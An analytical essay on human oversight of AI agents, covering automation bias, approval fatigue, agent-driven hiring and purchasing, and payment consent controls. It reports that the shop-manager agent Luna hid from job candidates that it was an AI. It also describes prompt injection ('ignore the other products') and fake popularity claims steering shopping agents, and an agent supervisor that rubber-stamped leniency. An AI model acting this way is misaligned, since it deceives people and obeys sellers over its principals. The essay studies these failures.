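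Automation bias affects experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated from tissue images whether a tumour-cell percentage was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 AI-supported assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the system 67 times. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so the study's automation bias rate was about 7% (38 of 560). Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. The 7% is too low as an estimate of *d*, because it is a share of all the assessments, including those where the system was right. The rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher.

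Other evidence suggests that the bias depends a good deal on who is reviewing and why. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online workers judging matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four negative results came from experts doing tasks that were part of their jobs, and the positive studies of experts doing such tasks found much weaker effects. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. If so, the firm should assign the checking to someone who knows the work and has a stake in the result.

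Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of human approval, to which the company sells an alternative. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. At those rates, the $5 check in the firm's example would be worth $1.70 at the start of the session and 50 cents by the end.

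I would not expect an accountant to do this badly, and the reasons lie in the design.

The testers worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, so a bad approval had no consequences. The 2025 survey found the most automation bias under those conditions. The figure was much higher in Yan's experiment, which put 113 people without software backgrounds in charge of a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the overreach. They had only 18 requests to read, and more than a third were bad, which would keep most people alert. Reviewers have much less reason to look closely when an agent is nearly always right.

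Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who had to approve each action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and then said yes too often. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Of the three answers, only "never" still blocks overreach when the person is too tired to review requests carefully.

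Poorly written approval requests weaken user review further. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. IMDA cites Tencent's coding agent, which adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands, including any side effects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, having them practise the work without AI, and keeping the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from the approval. That separation is difficult in a twelve-person firm, where nearly everyone benefits when the report goes out on time.

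### What usage data can and cannot show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise its coding agent in real use. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something needs attention.

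That may be right, but the data cannot show whether they step in at the right moments. The logs count interruptions but not the errors that everyone missed, so they can't be used to estimate *d*. Many interruptions had little to do with catching errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten.

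The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. An AI model made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic also could not see any review that took place outside its systems.

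Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. The senior accountant can't test the client's report that way. Anthropic warns that supervision may develop differently in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Fewer approvals or more

The argument for asking people to approve fewer actions is based on how they handle approvals now. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show that people are careless, but the contrast suggests that they engage more with a plan, which they can judge against what they wanted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms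 have also moved towards letting people review plans, edit proposed actions and redirect an agent while it works.

Automated checks can take over much of the rest. In Anthropic's test, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work. Together, the two results make a good case for automatic review of routine commands, and Anthropic made it the default on most of its plans in August 2026.

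The case against relying on an automated reviewer is strongest where a mistake is hard to define in advance. Anthropic's reviewer looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. An accounting mistake, such as counting a leased van as an asset, fits none of these categories. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. That separation is doubtful when one company built both the agent and its reviewer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

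Monitoring, like approval, can fail when people stop paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and warns that scrutiny can decay long before a visible failure. Monitoring also comes too late for an action that the firm cannot undo. Of the four components of oversight that Passi and Singh describe, an approval step most directly secures timely intervention, provided that the approver is paying attention.

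On balance, the accountancy firm should stop requiring approval for small orders but keep it for rejections and the client's report, which are few enough for someone to read properly. It should then check whether reviewers do read them properly. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, since few overrides and quick answers may indicate rubber-stamping. The same results may equally indicate a good agent, and planting errors, as Anthropic did, distinguishes the two. The partner could put ten known mistakes into draft reports over several months and count how many the senior accountant finds before signing. If the accountant finds only three, a second signature from someone equally busy will not help much, and the firm would do better to give the accountant more time, a list of source documents and fewer reports to check.

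## Hiring and managing people through an agent

The managing partner of the accountancy firm kept the final say over rejections, but how much control that gave the partner depends on what the agent had decided before the partner saw any names. Hiring starts with an advert and a set of criteria, followed by a shortlist, interviews and an offer, and some of the people hired are later dismissed. A person can change the result at every stage, but the later they step in, the fewer candidates they have left to choose from.

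### The advert and the criteria

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. Most felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said that his company doesn't use AI to make "any, like, real decisions in hiring". He also said that Google's Gemini transcribes his conversation with the hiring manager, picks out the themes and turns them into interview questions and a scoring rubric, which he hardly edits. His team once used one of these rubrics without reviewing it, and nobody noticed that the seventh item didn't belong in the assessment. This distorted the ranking of the candidates.

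Surati and colleagues call AI the "invisible architect" of hiring. A recruiter can make every final choice, but on terms that a model wrote. Their evidence is 22 recruiters' accounts of their own work. They found 19 of the 22 by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn, so only a small minority of the people they approached took part. The accounts can't show how common the problem is, or whether the companies hired worse people as a result, but they suggest that a firm should look for the agent's influence well before the final decision.

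Suppose the partner asks for "a careful accountant who can start within a fortnight", and the agent turns this into criteria that include five years of continuous employment. That rules out an applicant returning from parental leave before she has applied. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, found that they lean consistently to one side on several contested workplace questions, including employment gaps. The models also uniformly favoured using AI in hiring, so the firm shouldn't ask a model whether to do so.

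The agent may also respond to how an application is written. In simulations for *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a model had to shortlist four candidates from ten CV summaries. It chose people more often when it had written their summaries itself than when a human had. An applicant who happens to use the same model as the firm could therefore have an advantage. Human readers, however, may penalise CVs that seem too polished. Several of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed distrusted CVs that matched the advert too well, and one treated bold type as a warning sign.

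The partner can deal with some of this by reading the advert and criteria before publishing them. This might take ten minutes, less effort than any later check, and a correction applies to all 400 applicants.

### The shortlist and the rejected pile

Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants are suitable. The agent shortlists 20 people, of whom 15 are suitable. The partner interviews them, finds that three out of four could do the job, and concludes that the agent works well. In one sense it does, since 20 applicants picked at random would include only about two suitable people. But the 380 people it rejected include the other 25 suitable applicants, and nobody at the firm has read their applications.

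The agent's mistakes account for five of the 25 suitable people it turned away. Those five lost their places to people who couldn't do the job. The shortlist has only 20 places, so even a perfect agent would have turned away 20 suitable people.

At two minutes each, the partner would need nearly 13 hours to read all 380 rejected applications. Reading a random 38 of them would take about an hour and a quarter. On average, this sample would include 2.5 of the 25 suitable people, with a 7% chance of including none. Even if the agent had been perfect, the average would have been two, so the partner can't judge the agent from the number of suitable people in the sample.

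The partner can compare those two or three people with the weakest candidates on the shortlist and find out why the agent ranked them lower. If one of them is the returning parent, and the agent marked her down for the gap in her CV, the partner has found a fault in the criteria. The firm can then correct it and run all 400 applications through the agent again.

Reading the 40 applications just below the cut-off would probably find more suitable people than reading a random sample of the rejected applications, because a useful ranking puts most suitable applicants near the top. But only the random sample could find people the agent had badly misjudged. The partner has time to do both, if the agent hasn't already sent the rejections.

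The firm should also compare selection rates between groups. Suppose 200 of the applicants are men and 200 are women, and the agent shortlists 12 men and 8 women. The selection rates are 6% and 4%, a ratio of 0.67. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a sign of possible discrimination. Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that this is only a rule of thumb and may not suit other countries.

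The result is shaky because the numbers are so small. If one man's place had gone to a woman, the ratio would have been 0.82, which passes. If gender had no effect on selection, chance would still produce a gap of at least 12 to 8 about half the time. If the same rates continued over ten similar vacancies, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The firm should therefore keep the figures from each vacancy so that it can combine them.

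The ratio also doesn't account for suitability. If 24 of the 40 suitable applicants were men, choosing 20 of them fairly would produce 12 men and 8 women on average. But an agent that picked names at random would tend to pass the test over time while choosing mostly unsuitable people. A low ratio is a reason to read the rejected applications more closely, starting with those from the group that did worse.

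### Does a human reviewer correct the agent?

According to a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools don't reject applicants without human review. The main studies seem to disagree about whether this review helps.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, included to check that participants were paying attention. Names and student societies signalled race. Participants first chose without advice and then saw recommendations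 that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, basing the moderate bias on how real models had ranked CVs.

For high-status jobs, participants picked a white majority 49% of the time without advice. This rose to 75% when the advice moderately favoured white candidates, almost the same as the rate in the recommendations themselves, and to 90% when it favoured only white candidates. It fell to 9% when the advice favoured only non-white candidates. Even participants who considered the advice poor were 44.6% less likely to choose a white majority when it was severely biased against white candidates.

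The university's summary also reports that bias fell by 13% when people first took a test of their unconscious associations. This is weak support for bias training because none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a European Commission experiment that found much less deference. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and played a game that involved repaying a loan. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these people. The human resources professionals had to hire one person from each pair and earned more if that person had done more sums. The bankers chose whom to lend to.

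Some professionals chose alone, and the others had advice from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" system used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told the professionals which system they had and what this meant for discrimination.

Professionals chose the applicant with the AI system's strongest recommendation only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. In human resources, the applicants they chose averaged 59.9 sums with either system and 59.1 without one. If they had followed the generic system, the average would have been 64.8. The conference version of the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes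 that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The advice still affected who got chosen. With the generic system, professionals picked Italians less often. The report describes the result for gender in two ways. According to the executive summary, the generic system introduced a bias against women. The detailed results show that professionals who chose alone favoured women, and that both systems reduced this preference. A bias against women appeared among the men who used the generic system. The Commission's news item, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), reports that people were just as likely to follow either kind of advice. This is correct, but a reader could easily miss that neither kind had much influence.

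Kaya and Bogers found the most favourable result for human review, using 27 months of records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each of 58,765 vacancies, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the list and then search the database themselves, or ignore the list and only search. The study compared the shares of available women and available men who were selected as a ratio, where 1 means equal rates.

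| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI system's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI system's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters' own searches after seeing the list | 0.876 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |

Recruiters who reviewed the AI system's list made it fairer, but their choices from it were still slightly less balanced than those of recruiters who ignored it. The searches that recruiters did afterwards produced the most balanced results. Kaya and Bogers conclude that human and AI together are more than the sum of their parts.

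That conclusion may be too generous, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for. The AI system's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for those vacancies, against 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. The vacancies where recruiters used the list therefore seem to have started with a ratio about 0.03 higher, and the combined method's whole advantage was only 0.04. The improvement from 0.710 to 0.791 is more convincing, because both figures come from the same vacancies and lists.

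The ratios also compare people with everyone in the database, not just with those qualified for each job. Some of the imbalance could come from Jobindex having many vacancies in trades where most workers are men. The study measures whom recruiters contacted, because Jobindex doesn't know who got the job.

I think most of the disagreement between the studies comes from what the reviewers were choosing between.

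Wilson and colleagues gave people four equally good candidates, very little time and no stake in the outcome, so any hint could decide their choice. The applicants in the Commission's study differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had their own views about all of these. The Danish recruiters had real vacancies to fill and could look beyond the AI system's list. They also couldn't see names, photographs or gender, which the participants in the other two studies could see or infer.

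The partner's position is closer to the American experiment than to the Danish one. The partner sees only the agent's 20 names, and the difference between the 20th and 21st applicants is probably small, so the agent's order will decide which of them the partner considers. The firm could change this by giving the partner 60 applications in random order, with the names removed, and by making the other 340 easy to search. The partner should choose before seeing how the agent ranked the applicants.

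### The interview

An agent can also conduct interviews, which give the firm more information than a CV. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel report a field experiment with about 70,000 people who applied for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

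AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. The transcripts suggest that the results were better partly because the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job. The experiment was large and involved real hiring, but the jobs were entry-level and involved talking to customers by phone. An interview for a senior accountant may depend more on questions that nobody can plan.

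In two experiments reported in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from their CVs. Adding the AI ratings improved predictions of success most for junior candidates, whose CVs contain the least information. It added 0.18 for junior candidates, and 0.08 for the others, to the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate is rated above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

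If the firm's agent interviewed all 400 applicants, fewer good people would lose their chance because of a dull CV. The partner would still have to judge the answers, but nobody can listen to 400 interviews, so the partner may be tempted to read the agent's summaries instead. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he puts AI summaries straight into the file for the hiring manager, and that people very rarely go back to the transcript. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the agent left out an applicant's best answer. The partner should read the transcripts for the finalists and a few of the rejected applicants.

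### Working for Luna

The best-known case of an agent managing people is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, an AI research company, took a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company gave Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000 in April 2026, and told it to design the shop, choose the stock and hire the staff.

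Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed people by phone and decided whom to hire. According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it did not tell some candidates that it was an AI, because it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Those candidates had to decide whether to take a job without knowing that an AI would manage them. A person at the company could have prevented this by having each call start with a fixed sentence saying that Luna was an AI.

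Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Luna still has much power over their working lives. A post under its name, *On Running a Real Business*, lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no human approved in advance.

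In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. To the company's knowledge, no AI boss had fired anyone before. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* gives a less dramatic account, based on the conversation logs. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but lost track of it, and someone had to tell it to look the policy up.

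The company had asked Luna to check the worker's attendance against the policy, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Luna first suggested a formal warning, although the worker had received repeated warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

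So "fired" overstates what Luna did. People raised the matter, pointed to the rule, steered the agent past its first answer and ended the contract. Andon Labs acknowledged that it had to prompt Luna. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs also said a human manager would probably have reached the same decision sooner. That seems likely, and it suggests that Luna's main failing as a manager was neglect, since it had a policy and evidence that someone was breaking it but did not act until a person intervened.

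The Star reports that Andon Labs wanted to test whether its agent, Luna, could run a real business with minimal human intervention. People intervened a good deal, which probably made the process safer for the worker but also makes Luna's recommendation poor evidence that dismissal was right. A manager who wants to dismiss someone can keep giving an agent "guidance" until it agrees, then present the result as an impartial finding. Whoever reviews a dismissal should therefore see every answer the agent gave, which here would include Luna's initial suggestion of a warning.

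The reviewer should also check the facts against something other than the agent's records. If an agent moves a shift from ten o'clock to nine and the worker doesn't see the message, the worker will appear to be late. The reports don't suggest this happened at Andon Market, where 17 late arrivals would be hard to explain that way. But when an agent sets the schedule, records attendance and recommends the penalty, the worker has no independent record to cite. Someone has to hear the worker's side before the dismissal, because reinstating a person afterwards is slow and may not repair the harm.

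Other workers at the shop described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynetnews. The staff is too small to indicate how people in general would feel, but the reaction shows that employees may object to an AI manager even with the legal protections Andon Labs provides.

### Who made the decision, in law

When an applicant complains about a rejection, the employer can blame its hiring software, and the company that supplied the software can say the employer is responsible. The American case *Mobley v. Workday* tests the software company's defence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging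 discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Mobley alleges that the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, because its customers control their own hiring. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone to whom an employer has delegated part of its work. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

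In such a case, it matters who actually considered the applications, which the firm should want to know anyway. If the agent only sorts them and the partner reads them all, the developer can fairly say that the partner decided. That claim is much harder to believe if the agent rejects 380 people whom nobody at the firm has considered, regardless of who has the final say under the contract.

Under a law Connecticut passed in 2026, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by arguing that it used an automated tool. The applicant still has to show discrimination, but the employer no longer gains any advantage by knowing less about how the agent chose its shortlist.

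The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or inform decisions about promotion and dismissal. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that such a system is in use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a postponement agreed that year moved the start to 2 December 2027.

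The Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The experiments give some reason to doubt that awareness will be enough. The American participants who thought the advice was poor still largely followed it. The European professionals knew which system they had, but those with the discriminatory one rated it as fair as the others rated theirs. A legal article, also called *Better together*, argues that lawmakers expect human oversight to correct errors, make someone accountable and bring empathy to decisions, but that the Act only partly turns these expectations into requirements.

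Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the joint results of the human and the AI system, rather than testing the AI system alone. For the accountancy firm, this means recording three lists for each vacancy: the agent's choices, the partner's choices and the people who got interviews. If the partner's list is nearly always the same as the agent's, the firm can't show that its review changes anything. If the lists differ, the firm can check whether the partner's changes brought in better candidates or merely people who resembled the existing staff. The professionals in the Commission's study also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI system. The firm could make it a rule that the partner writes down a job-related reason for each name added or removed, and for a few of those left unchanged.

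## Letting an agent buy and negotiate

Less is usually at stake in buying than in hiring, because the accountancy firm can return a chair. But the seller gains when the firm's agent chooses badly or pays too much. The buyer has something to decide at every step, from stating a preference to disputing a charge, though there is often less to decide than it seems.

### Stating preferences and searching

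The office manager who asks an agent for "a good desk for about $400" has decided little beyond the price range. The agent has to guess whether the desk must fit the alcove by the window, whether second-hand will do, and whether "about $400" includes $450. The manager could answer all three questions in a minute, and the easiest time to do so is when making the request.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, each agent worked from an interview that lasted less than ten minutes. One agent bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The snowboard suited his taste, but the agent had no information about what he had at home. A list of what a firm already owns may help its agent as much as a description of what the firm wants.

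The buyer also decides where the agent may search, but shops can block it. Muse, Meta's personal agent, can check out at stores that run on Shopify, but Amazon blocks it (Albu, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, 2026). An agent that can't open Amazon may still present the best desk it found as the best desk for the money. The manager should ask it to list the shops it searched and the ones it couldn't enter.

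### Comparing offers

The agent compares products largely by reading text that sellers wrote. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such text changes a model's choice. Each of the 200 shopping requests in the test came with five products, one that met every requirement and four that each missed one, such as the preferred brand. The researchers then altered one of the weaker products and counted how often four models still chose the right one.

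| Change to a weaker product | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Moving it to the top or bottom of the list | Between −3 and +2 |
| Claiming that thousands of people had bought it | Between −24.5 and −18.5 |
| Attributing it to an invented leading brand | Between −10 and −5.5 |
| Announcing a flash sale or low stock | −18 for GPT-4o; between −2.5 and +0.5 for the others |
| Adding a command to ignore the other products | −46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro; between −8.5 and +4.5 for the others |

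A claim of popularity misled every model, especially Gemini 3 Pro, the newest one tested. Only one product met all the buyer's stated requirements, so the models had no need to treat popularity as a sign of quality, as people often sensibly do. Newer models are now on sale, so the exact figures may be out of date, but the office manager has no good reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

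The loss on each purchase may be small. In a hiring version of the test, GPT-4o became almost immune when the best candidate beat the others on two of three criteria instead of one. If the same holds for shopping, a seller can mainly take sales from products only slightly better than its own. But if the one requirement the popular desk misses is the width of the alcove, the buyer can't use it there.

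Warning GPT-4o about such claims in its instructions reduced the effect of popularity from 19.5 points to 8.5. The warning is free and worth adding. The manager could also ask the agent for the three best options, with each requirement marked as met or not, and then choose among them on the facts that matter to the firm without repeating the search.

### A market with agents on both sides

Some purchases also involve haggling. Project Deal is the fullest account so far of agents haggling over real goods. Anthropic ran it for a week in December 2025 with 69 employees from its San Francisco office. Claude, its AI model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for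 what the agent had bought and sold.

The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging service, without human approval. An agent couldn't ask its principal questions, and the principal couldn't step in. Anthropic says it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants judged all four sets of results in a survey before they learned that the models differed and which version was real. In the real market, which used only Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met and exchanged the goods.

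In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so the weaker model cost its user about 12% or 13% of that. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

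These estimates may be somewhat too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect of the tactics was not statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for this. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. The agents could follow instructions about manner, since one of them haggled throughout as an exasperated cowboy because the person it represented had asked it to. A buyer who wants to influence the price would probably do better to give the agent a number, such as the most the firm will pay, than to tell it to be tough.

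### Satisfied buyers

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily occur by chance.

The 11 weren't necessarily mistaken, since someone may reasonably prefer a set of purchases that includes a book they love, even if the agent overpaid for it by $3. But nobody would have learned about the difference in prices from the ratings or the rankings. These people could also compare four sets of results, while the office manager will see only one desk at one price.

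If the manager likes the desk, the result was acceptable, but a good result is weak evidence of control, as with the husky classifier. The firm would learn more by occasionally giving the same request to a second agent or phoning a supplier for a quote.

Project Deal was a pilot whose volunteers worked for the company that makes the agents and spent that company's money. They were probably more trusting and easier to please than most customers, so the finding that 46% would pay for such a service is weak evidence about the public. Claude also represented both sides of every deal, and colleagues had little reason to cheat each other. The price difference is better evidence than the survey because assignment was random, but it comes from second-hand goods with no fixed price, so the firm can't use it to estimate what a stronger model would save on a new printer.

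### Agents that people can talk round

Anthropic's employees were far less cooperative in an earlier experiment. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which later opened the shop that Luna manages, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase, employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that the company "would not hire" Claudius.

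Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. Claudius ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic found that making Claudius follow procedures was among the changes that helped most.

Adding a supervisor helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents also welcomed an employee's proposal for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic notes that the two agents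 used the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. A firm that has one agent approve another's purchases would probably have the same problem.

Claudius mostly dealt with customers who wanted low prices, while the accountancy firm's agent will deal with sellers who want high ones. But Anthropic suspects that Claudius was easy to push because models are trained to be helpful, and a helpful buyer could be just as easy to push. Throughout the second phase, Claudius could not make payments, so it had to go to a human before each purchase.

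### Approving the purchase

Two consumer agents launched in autumn 2026 also leave the final decision to a person. OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September, as Bonifacic reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026). In November it added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets the agents pay and was at first available only to American Pro subscribers. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that users review the items and the total, pick a card, and approve the purchase, for example with a fingerprint or face scan.

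Meta's Muse can keep comparing products after the user closes the app. But the user must approve each purchase separately, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store within weeks of its launch, CBS News reported in *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). Yet most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to Sataua's *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026). The approval step may explain why Muse is popular despite this distrust.

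A buyer can still refuse a purchase at checkout, but by then the agent has chosen the shops, interpreted the requirements and discarded the alternatives. Refusing doesn't undo those choices. Approving the order with a fingerprint identifies the buyer but doesn't prove that they read it.

Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants its agents to have more control over purchases. Telling an agent to ask first won't replace the approval step. *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, an OpenAI help page, warns that a saved instruction such as "ask me before using credits" doesn't add an approval step, and that ChatGPT can still use paid credits automatically. The warning concerns OpenAI's own charges, but a shopper could easily make the same mistake of relying on such an instruction.

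The accountancy firm has exempted small orders from approval, so it needs a way to consent to them in advance, with a limit the agent can't exceed.

### How payment systems record consent

ChatGPT Wallet gives the agent a token instead of the card number. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical standard for payments by agents, gives each token a maximum amount and an expiry date. If a manager approves a $400 desk, the agent can't use that token to buy a $900 one or to buy anything after the token expires, but it could still buy the wrong desk for $390.

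Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, also records what the buyer agreed to. The records, called "mandates", carry a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. If the office manager is present, they sign a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. If not, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as "one desk, up to $400, delivered by Friday", and the agent may buy once an offer meets them. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether a person was present.

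The card networks have similar schemes, Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025. They issue tokens for agents to use and let cardholders set limits on them. The tokens let a bank tell an authorised agent from a thief with a stolen card number, which is otherwise difficult when the thief also uses software to fill in a form.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes stricter controls for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. Before each payment, ordinary software runs eight checks, including checks on the payment's size, time and recipient and on the remaining budget. A payment that fails any check goes to the owner's phone for approval, as does the first payment to a new recipient. Raising a limit requires a fingerprint or face scan. The target, which has yet to be tested, is to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or referring no more than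 5% of legitimate ones. The design works only if the agent has no other way to sign a payment.

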